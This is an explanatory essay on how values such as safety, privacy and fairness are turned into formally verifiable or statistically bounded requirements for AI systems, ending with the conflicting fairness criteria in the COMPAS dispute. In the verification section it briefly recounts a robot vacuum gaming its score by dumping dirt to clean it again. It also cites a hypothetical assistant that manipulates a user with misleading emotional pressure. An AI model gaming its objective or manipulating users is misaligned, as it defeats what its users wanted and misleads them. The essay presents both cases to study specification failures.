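# Mathematical guarantees of human values in AI: how they are made and what they leave out

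## What it means to guarantee a value mathematically

A mathematical guarantee of a value is a proof or statistical bound showing that an AI system meets an exact requirement, which stands in for something people care about, such as fairness, safety or privacy. Doctors, judges, employers and carmakers now use AI systems whose workings nobody can read line by line, and testing covers only a small share of the cases these systems will handle. A guarantee goes further than good test results, but only for the requirement as written and under stated assumptions. The work draws on two older fields, formal methods, a branch of computer science that provides ways to specify what a program must do and prove that it does so, and statistics, which provides ways to reason from a sample to unseen cases.

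### How "trustworthy" became a list

Engineers called computers trustworthy, or hoped to, well before they applied the word to AI. The US National Academies published the report *Trust in Cyberspace* in 1999, and in January 2002 Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". The company white paper behind the memo named four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists six properties that the word had come to mean after two decades of research: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. The list no longer included business integrity, which concerned the company rather than its software.

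Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, then extended the list for AI by adding accuracy on data new to the system, robustness to small changes in the input, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability, and the ethical collection and use of data.

Europe arrived at a similar list through public consultation. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented guidelines whose first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Trustworthy AI, on their account, is lawful, ethical and robust, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements under those headings:

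- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In July 2020 the group turned these seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and for organisations that deploy AI. The requirements vary widely in how measurable they are. An engineer can put a number on accuracy, which falls under robustness, but not on benefit to "all human beings, including future generations", which falls under well-being.

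ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, includes checking in its definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) observes that researchers now treat each property as a target and usually expect a trustworthy system to meet all of them at once. Wing instead expected trade-offs, and pointed out that some reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other.

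### System, conditions, property

Wing proposed applying formal methods to this longer list. Every guarantee then takes the same basic form, which logicians write as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M satisfies property P in conditions E.

In an office lift, for example, M is the program that controls the motor and doors, and P is the requirement that the car never moves while its doors are open. E is what the engineers assume about everything else: the door sensor reports correctly, the load stays under 630 kilograms, and the brake closes within half a second. A proof of E, M ⊨ P shows that, as long as E holds, no sequence of button presses can make the car move with its doors open. If somebody tapes over the door sensor, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to that lift.

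*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier, a tool that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails, which engineers can use to find the fault. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) states the same kind of guarantee as a conditional: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. Most disputes about a guarantee concern the assumptions or the wording of the requirements, and rarely the mathematics connecting them.

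All three letters are harder to fill in when the system learns from data. An engineer knows exactly how a lift controller works because someone wrote it. A neural network has too many parameters for anyone to read, and retraining changes them. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that two versions count as the same system if they perform the same function and meet the same trustworthiness criteria at compatible levels. A retrained model could count as the same system and still need a new proof, because the old proof applied only to the old parameters.

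Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables E would need for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. If E instead allows every conceivable behaviour of other drivers, the verifier reports many failures that could never happen. P is also hard to write, because no one has an exact definition of how a human being looks to a camera. They therefore leave the camera software without a full specification and specify the whole car, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving.

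Wing adds D, for data, and writes D, M ⊨ P. D covers the available data and the data the model will receive later. An employer wants a recruiting model to be fair to future applicants as well as past ones, but not to every imaginable population, so someone has to say which future populations count as similar enough. Wing admits that this looks circular, because the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests checking them separately with statistical tools, or starting from a description of the data simple enough for a person to inspect.

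She also says that engineers can verify only the properties they can formalise, which may never include transparency and ethics. The published version of the article, Wing (2021), adds that law, policy and social norms might provide a context for asking formal questions about such properties.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof can cover every permitted input. By April 2026, ten AI agents had built a file-compression library, lean-zip, and proved it correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different files of just 100 bytes. The proof covers them all because it follows the steps of the program instead of going through the files one by one.

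One kind of mathematical guarantee is a probability bound computed from a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 299 of a system's decisions at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1% or more, a sample with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). The auditor can therefore state that the error rate is below 1%, accepting a 5% chance that the statement is wrong. This accepted chance is called the failure probability, δ. Lowering the bound to one in a million at the same δ requires about three million decisions with no errors. Russell and colleagues complained that the corresponding bounds for learning algorithms mostly assumed unrealistically simple settings, such as independent cases from one unchanging source, and required prohibitively large samples even then.

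One way to guarantee a property is to build it into the procedure. For example, a survey that asks people whether they evade tax can protect them with a coin. Each person tosses it in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" three times in four and an honest taxpayer one time in four, so a "yes" can at most triple the odds that someone is an evader. The surveyor can still estimate how common evasion is. If 40% of the answers are "yes", about 30% of respondents evade tax. The coin provides the same protection whoever answers. Differential privacy, a widely used definition of privacy, also limits how far probabilities can differ. Engineers call the general approach "correct by construction", and Wing asks whether they could extend it to machine learning by imposing the property P as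 a constraint during training.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification expresses what people wanted. Russell and colleagues phrase verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation as "Did I build the right system?"

A lift that never moves satisfies the requirement about open doors and would pass verification, but its tenants would soon notice the problem. Other cases take longer to notice. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a well-known textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner has the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It keeps raising its score by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The designer should have written a requirement about the state of the floor. No proof could have caught the mistake, because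 "desirable" has no formal definition to compare the requirement with. Validation therefore depends on people's judgement, on trials and on experience in use.

A verified system can also fail because an assumption is false. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which an AI agent attacked lean-zip with fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with malformed input, after the theorems and documentation had been removed from the code. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the underlying software whose correctness is assumed in every Lean proof. It also crashed the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which nobody had verified, using a 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes.

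This is good evidence for verification, though it comes from one program and one weekend. The runtime fault was a false assumption in E, and the crash came from a requirement nobody had written. The round-trip theorem also has a validation gap. It does not alone establish that lean-zip compresses anything, because a program that left every file at its original size could also return the original intact.

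### Trustworthiness and trust

People may not trust an AI system even if the proof is sound, the assumptions hold and the requirement is the right one. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) separates trustworthiness, a property of the AI system, from trust, an attitude that users grant or withhold. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) starts from a common definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. A guarantee concerns the system's trustworthiness, and its effect on trust depends on who issues it and what people think of the issuer. Some philosophers dispute that people can trust a machine at all.

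Most people will never read a proof. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public relies on institutions having safeguards that work, rather than assessing individual AI systems. Consistent with this, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, found in surveys of 3,235 people in Britain and Japan that, in both countries, those who trusted the government, university scientists and other people more also trusted AI more. The surveys all took place in November 2024, so they cannot show which attitude produces the other.

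The link may even run the other way. *Conditional Values* (2026) raises the possibility that people who regard their institutions as corrupt or biased welcome AI as a cleaner alternative. An official certificate could then reassure people who trust their institutions and put off those who don't. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it hoped that checking high-risk systems before sale would make them trustworthy and so encourage people to use them. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that this conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. More trust is also not always better, since some distrust keeps people checking.

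### What researchers intend and what they check

Researchers also mix the two ideas up. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). It screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that dealt with it substantially. It sorted the values in those papers into intended values (those a system is supposed to serve), embodied values (those its makers have built into the design) and realised values (those that show up in practice).

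Intended values were easy to count, with transparency appearing in 26 papers, fairness in 19, accountability in 12 and privacy in eight. For embodied and realised values, the review gives examples instead of totals. A certification label, for example, embodies its value only to the extent that it reflects the system's actual compliance with the criteria. An explanation that designers add to justify trust may in practice foster unfounded belief in the system.

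Wing thought that transparency, the value these researchers aim for most often, might be hard to formalise. Safety, a staple of formal methods, was a dimension of trustworthiness in only three of the 43 papers. Thirty-four papers contained no explicit verification or validation. Of the other nine, five relied on surveys, which record what people think of a system but cannot show that it has a given property. Mehrotra and colleagues criticise this confusion between measuring trust and measuring trustworthiness. Their search would have missed papers that prove a privacy or fairness property without using the word "trustworthiness", so the figures probably understate how often researchers elsewhere prove such properties.

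Putting an intended value into practice takes a series of decisions, and each can lose part of what was intended. Someone has to restate the value as a checkable requirement, choose between any competing criteria, and set the threshold and the acceptable risk of error. Engineers then obtain the guarantee by using data to bound the system's behaviour, proving a property for every permitted input, or modelling the system's environment. An assessor certifies the product against a standard, and then someone has to monitor it in use.

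## Turning a value into a requirement that can be checked

Operationalising a value means replacing a word such as "privacy" with something an engineer can measure or check. The result is a specification, the exact statement of the property a system must have. Somebody has to produce it by judgement rather than calculation, deciding what the word means, what the value requires in a particular setting, and which observable facts will represent it.

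### Value, norm, requirement

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel arranges these decisions in a values hierarchy, with a value at the top, norms below it that specify what the value requires in a given setting, and design requirements at the bottom. His standard example is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) lists the requirements as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, both of which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

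That floor area is about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. The idea of welfare does not imply 450 rather than 600, and *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020), which applies the hierarchy to AI, stresses that the lower levels are not deduced from the higher ones. But each requirement exists "for the sake of" the norm above it, so a critic can always ask whether it serves that norm. When somebody at van de Poel's lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all, he agreed that the question matters but said that his method does not cover it.

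Designers also need to settle what a value means before they derive norms from it. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and applies them to a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little information as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy is control, the app needs a screen where users choose who sees what, and a database that stores their choices. If privacy means that information flows only where the setting makes it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers have to establish the norms for that setting and build them into the app.

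Values can also conflict. In lecture slides with the same title, Van de Poel scores three imaginary designs for privacy (weight 3) and explainability (weight 2). Design A scores 5 and 1, B scores 3 and 3, and C scores 2 and 5, so A wins with 17 points, against 15 for B and 16 for C. With equal weights, C would win. If the designers instead require at least 3 on each value, only B qualifies, although it had the lowest weighted score. Designers can also specify a value differently. Privacy defined as secrecy may conflict with explainability in cases where privacy defined as informed consent does not, but Van de Poel warns that respecifying a value can relax it unacceptably.

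### Grading a product from A to G

The German electrical engineering association VDE wanted a description of AI trustworthiness that shoppers could read, and modelled it on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022). The resulting specification, VDE SPEC 90012, appears in Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. Under the value of privacy, for example, one criterion is the protection of personal data. One of its indicators is the question of how anonymous the data are, and the observables are the possible answers, graded from A to G. A justified claim that the dataset contains no personal data gets an A, using pseudonyms gets a D, and taking no measures gets a G. Differential privacy, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, gets a C.

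To combine grades, an assessor converts the letters to scores from 0 (A) to 6 (G), averages them and rounds. Averaging can hide a very bad grade. Fairness, for example, has three equally weighted criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose a company selling recruitment software did nothing about fairness during development and gets a G there, but gets an A for both its suppliers' working conditions and its use of renewable energy. Its average is (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C for fairness. An employer would probably think that C describes how the software treats applicants.

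The scheme also gives credit for committing to a fairness definition without prescribing one, although common definitions conflict. Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that every level requires new normative decisions. In *Implementing AI ethics*, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) argue that the scheme needs another level, with action-guiding principles between values and criteria, because values describe what is good but developers need to know what to do.

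### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules give a robot instructions of the form "when this happens, do that, unless...". They are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they govern how a system responds to particular situations, not its overall goals. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write them. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users pick a principle, find an actionable proxy for it, match the proxy to something the machine can detect or do, and then write the rule. The proxy for respect for autonomy, for instance, is assent, which the robot detects by voice recognition.

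Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It fetches ingredients for a pasta dish and calls for help after a fall. Its camera raises a privacy problem from the start, and the person on the floor may not want anyone called. Calinescu and colleagues treat this wish as a matter of autonomy. If privacy means control over who learns what, it is a matter of privacy too. Two of the original rules, in plain English, were:

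- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the person falls at 12:00 and refuses help. The robot must not call before 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, so the robot must call by 12:03, and it cannot obey both rules. The second rule has a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for the person who needs help most.

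The repaired rule forbids the call for one minute, and only if the person is responsive and withholds assent. In the example, the ban now ends at 12:01, which leaves two minutes to report the fire. If the person does not respond when the robot asks "Are you okay?", the robot calls for help.

This exception is a value choice because it puts safety first when people cannot express a wish and gives weight to their wish when they can, even if a blow to the head has left them confused. Shortening the ban is also a value choice. The shorter ban applies to every fall, so a refusal now stops the robot from calling for one minute instead of four, even when nothing is burning. After that minute, the rule neither requires the call nor forbids it. The engineers could have kept the four-minute ban and let only a smoke alarm override it. The robot also has to listen and watch more closely to find out whether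 someone is responsive, which reduces people's privacy somewhat.

Such details are easy to lose in ordinary prose. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot would enforce the repaired rule by blocking the call unless the person assents or a more urgent rule applies. Taken literally, this would again block the call for the unconscious person, who cannot assent.

Software can find many of these faults. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that translates rules into logic and checks for five kinds of problem: rules that can't be triggered without breaking another rule, rules that clash in some situation, redundant rules, rule sets that block something the system is supposed to do, and rule sets that permit something harmful. In a trial of an earlier version, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, wrote 233 rules, and the checks found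 40 problems. The tool can detect blocked functions and permitted harms only if someone has listed them beforehand.

The tool also leaves people to resolve the conflicts it finds. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a patient's new consent allows only partial tracking and takes effect while the system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors. The system would have to stop monitoring to respect the consent, but continue to meet its monitoring goal. The tool identified the clashing rules but could not determine whether privacy or monitoring should give way.

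Even "unless" needs a definition. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses the rule that a robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. If "unless" means "or", one way of combining the exceptions is "(open or undressed) and (open or distressed)". When the user is undressed but calm, the second bracket is true only if the robot opens the curtains. Nesting the exceptions fixes this by making distress an exception to the exception for undress.

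### Obligations and priorities

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard form adds to ordinary logic an operator O, meaning "it is obligatory that". An act p is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory (O¬p), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬p). An obligation can hold without anyone fulfilling it, so the logic can describe a robot that breaks its rules. The standard form also assumes that obligations never conflict, so if p is obligatory, not doing p is not obligatory (Op → ¬O¬p). The care robot's original rules break this assumption in the fire, where they produce both O(call) and O(¬call). This is a contradiction, and the logic provides no way to choose between the two obligations.

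Drechsler and Plump (2026) report in *Formal Raising* that Priya and Rao combined deontic logic with operators for time, such as "always" and "next", to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Simple rules may not need such specialised logics. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates SLEEC rules into classical logic and leaves the specialised logics for more complex norms.

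Drechsler and Plump handle conflicts between ethical properties by ranking them. Each property has a priority and a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if not. To compare two actions, their program counts violations at the highest priority, then at the next, and stops at the first level where the counts differ. It ranks the action with fewer violations at that level higher. Before comparing actions, the program rejects any that break a "hard" rule if an alternative breaks none.

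With their illustrative priorities, the care robot's choice when a conscious person refuses help and the robot predicts serious harm looks like this:

| Property | Priority | Call for help | Respect the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid serious harm | 90 | satisfied | violated |
| Respect autonomy | 70 | violated | satisfied |
| Privacy | 40 | violated | satisfied |

The robot calls because the comparison ends at level 90, before it reaches the two violations further down. If the robot predicts no serious harm, the refusal takes priority and it doesn't call. The decision therefore depends on whether serious harm is predicted, an entry that can only be true or false and cannot record a 5% chance.

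The demonstrator is a short C program, and its examples work in the same way. It ranks lying to an attacker above revealing where a potential victim is, and it selects disclosing confidential information in an emergency, without a written exception for either case. If two actions have identical violations, it reports that the ethical model cannot decide between them. The examples test the hard rule, non-discrimination, against a minor inconvenience. But protection of life is an ordinary property in the table, so the same program would also let someone die if the only way to save them used a discriminatory criterion.

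The program chooses between actions that somebody has already described in true-or-false terms. *Formal Raising* takes its name from the idea of using such properties to train a model, which is still a proposal. Drechsler and Plump say that formal properties cannot determine which ethics a society should choose, and that formalisation exposes disagreements, such as those over privacy and transparency, without settling them. Formal properties also cannot make up for a faulty world model, the mathematical description of the surroundings in which the system acts.

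### Testing the translation

Van de Poel proposes judging a set of requirements by asking whether meeting them counts as respecting the value they are meant to express. Rules under which an unconscious person would be left on the floor would fail this test. The test is harder to apply when a requirement looks sensible and its failure can be seen only in data.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow construct validity from the social sciences, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Their best example is the software that American hospitals and insurers use to pick patients for programmes that offer extra support. The patients with the greatest needs should benefit most. Need is hard to observe, so many of these models predict the cost of a patient's care instead.

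Suppose two patients each need ten appointments a year, at $200 per appointment. One attends all ten and costs $2,000. The other can get to the clinic only five times and costs $1,000. If the programme admits everyone who costs more than $1,500, it turns away a patient who is just as ill and has less access to care. An engineer could still prove that the software applies the $1,500 rule without error.

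Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. As a measure of health, cost does well on the most superficial aspect, face validity, because sicker patients tend to cost more. It fails on content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It also fails on discriminant validity, which requires a measure not to pick up something else. In one model that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although racial health disparities in the United States would suggest a higher share. Cost fails on predictive validity too, because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Agreement with other measures would not have been reassuring if those also relied on cost.

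Validity is a matter of degree, so these tests cannot certify a translation as correct, but they can help an assessor decide what to examine. They also apply well beyond health care. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to question the use of language models to grade other models' output.

### Contested and thick concepts

People mostly agree on what need for care means, even though it is hard to measure, but they disagree about what fairness means. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts such as democracy and social justice "essentially contested": each side has respectable arguments for its own use of the word, and no further evidence would end the dispute. Jacobs and Wallach say fairness is one of these concepts. They argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really about what fairness is, and that people should conduct them as arguments about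 values. They ask anyone who measures fairness to state which understanding of it the formula expresses, but do not require people to agree on one first.

In 1985 Bernard Williams drew attention to what he called thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark cruel both describes it and condemns it. Williams doubted that anyone could apply such a word correctly to new cases without grasping why people care about it. "Manipulation" is also a thick concept. In another example from Drechsler and Plump, one assistant steers a user with misleading emotional pressure, while another sets out the facts, makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the user. The program ranks the second assistant higher, but only because someone has already labelled the first as manipulative. Drechsler and Plump concede that the program cannot check whether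 that label is correct. A classifier trained on human judgements might supply the label, but the guarantee would then cover only what follows from the classifier's answer.

### Vagueness and hard choices

A word can also lack a clear boundary. For the care robot, "unresponsive" is such a word, since a fallen person might groan or open one eye. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) starts from an old puzzle of the same kind, how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. It then matches three philosophical accounts of vagueness to three approaches to AI.

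Epistemicists hold that an exact boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is. The corresponding approach is to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, which works badly where behaviour is hard to observe or where observing it amounts to surveillance. Ontic incomparabilists hold that there is no objective basis for preferring one boundary to another. They stress the right to refuse a system, though it is unclear how refusal alone leads to a fairer one. Semantic indeterminists hold that the boundary lies wherever a community agrees to draw it. Dobbe and colleagues put much of the work on fairness metrics in this group, and object that "fairness" means different things to computer scientists and to everyone else.

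An earlier version of the paper, by Dobbe and colleagues (2019), describes a dispute over whether a system was safe. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them involving people of colour, and called the system unsafe for police use. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a task. Amazon judged safety by whether the product worked as agreed with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by whether the product protected people whom the police might misidentify. More testing would not show which definition of "safe" to use.

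Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone cannot resolve such vagueness, and that developers should give the people affected a way to object while a system is still in development. They borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who uses it for a choice that matters between options that differ in kind, neither of which is better. They are right that mathematics cannot make such a choice. But deliberation has to end in a decision, because the robot will either call for help or not.

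### The case for an explicit rule

If nobody writes a rule, the robot's training data or a programmer's habits will determine how it behaves. The Delft Design for Values Institute argues that explicit choices let the people affected hold designers to account. Drechsler and Plump add that two institutions could run the same program with different priorities and see where their decisions differ. The care robot supports the argument for explicit rules. Its rule for treating unconscious people was bad, but because it was written down, a tool could find the fault and people could argue about how to fix it.

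The reply is weaker when few people can read the rule. Jacobs and Wallach warn that expressing a dispute about values in mathematics makes it inaccessible to the people with the most at stake. A daughter who learns that her father's refusal binds the robot for one minute can object that a minute is too short. If she sees only a C for fairness, she cannot tell that the grade may reflect the supplier's electricity.

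## Choosing a fairness criterion when the criteria conflict

A fairness criterion is a formula that defines when decisions about groups or individuals count as fair. Most criteria compare a system's predictions with later outcomes in each group, so an auditor can calculate them without seeing how the system works. The common criteria conflict in most real cases, so whoever writes the specification has to choose between them.

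Suppose a court is considering a program that predicts which defendants would reoffend if released, and plans to detain those the program labels high risk. The court tests it on 1,000 people from each of two groups. The base rate, the share who would reoffend, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Would reoffend, labelled low risk | 100 | 40 |
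| Would not reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Would not reoffend, labelled low risk | 400 | 760 |

### Five criteria

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person would reoffend, Ŷ = 1 means the program labels the person high risk, and S is a risk score. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) is the share of people labeled high risk in group A who would reoffend.

Demographic parity requires the program to label the same share of each group high risk: P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B). The moral idea is that benefits and burdens should fall on groups in proportion to their size. The program fails this criterion because it labels 50% of one group high risk and 20% of the other. As Hedden (2021) points out in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, a program that never made a mistake would also fail, because the groups' base rates differ. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova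 (2017) thinks demographic parity suits hiring and admissions, where the American four-fifths rule is a looser version of it, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

Equalised odds requires the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to each be the same in both groups. The FPR is the share of people who would not reoffend that get a high-risk label, and the FNR is the share of people who would reoffend that get a low-risk label. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, B) and P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, B). The idea is that people who behave alike should be treated alike, whatever their group. Suppose the FNR is 20% in both groups, but the FPR is 100/500 = 20% in group A and 40/800 = 5% in group B. This violates equalised odds, because people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be locked up if they are in group A.

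Predictive parity requires high-risk labels to be correct equally often in both groups: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B). The share of high-risk labels that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV). The criterion is meant to make a label equally good evidence about everyone who gets it. The program passes because its PPV is 80% in both groups.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s. If the scores are calibrated, 30% of people with a 30% risk score reoffend in each group. Some researchers drop the final "= s" and require only that the groups match. If the court sees only the two labels, the program fails both versions, because a low-risk label means a 20% risk in group A and a 5% risk in group B.

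Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) to express the principle that similar people deserve similar treatment. The formula is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different two people x and y are for the task, M(x) gives the probability of each decision about x, and D measures how far the two people's probabilities differ. Somebody has to supply d, and most of the ethical argument is about which differences to count. We can't work out d from the table above because it contains only totals. Detaining all 2,000 people would satisfy individual fairness, demographic parity and equalised odds.

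### Why they conflict

Chouldechova connects the error rates to the base rate, p, in one equation. In a group of N people, pN would reoffend, and the program correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who would not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

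FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups. Retraining cannot close this gap as long as the PPV and FNR stay equal across the groups at these values.

The equation has a loophole, because a PPV of 100% makes the FPR zero in both groups, even if the program misses many people who would reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem without this loophole. It shows that risk scores can meet three conditions together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would reoffend, and the same average score in both groups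 for people who would not.

To do the proof with the court's numbers, let x be the average score of people who would not reoffend and y the average score of those who would. Calibration requires each group's scores to add up to the number of its members who would reoffend. For group A this means 500x + 500y = 500, or x + y = 1. For group B it means 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and the program could satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though this would be useless to a judge.

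Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's hunches.

### COMPAS

The theorems came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a program sold by the company Northpointe. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used its scores, from 1 to 10, mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

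| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New offence recorded within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Score above 4 | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups, which ProPublica's own figures confirm. Other researchers found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. Both sides cited valid statistics, but because the groups had different base rates, no imperfect program could have met both standards.

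Northpointe still had some choice. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both groups as it had for Black defendants, the equation would give a false positive rate of 27% for white defendants, not 23%. Criminal records do not account for the whole gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that Black defendants' odds of a high score were 2.6 times those of white defendants, and still 1.72 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

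The data also had faults. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but hardly affects the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The records also show arrests and charges rather than offences, which is a deeper problem because police in the United States solve fewer than half of violent crimes.

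### Relaxing a criterion

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) surveys proposals made since Raghavan helped prove the theorem. One is to give up part of what the criteria demand. The court could keep the PPV at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but by the equation, the group's false negative rate would then be 80%. The program would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who would reoffend, instead of 100. Chouldechova calculates that matching COMPAS's false positive rates in this way would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders.

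She prefers, at least in some cases, to equalise the error rates and let the PPV differ. If the court had only the two labels, it could do this by lottery, releasing 4% of the people in group B labelled high-risk and detaining 16% of those labelled low-risk. Both error rates in group B would then be 20%, as in group A. But the court would detain 160 people in group B who would not reoffend, up from 40, and nobody in group A would benefit. A person in group B with a 5% risk would have a 16% chance of detention, while a person in group A with a 20% risk and the same label would have no chance of it.

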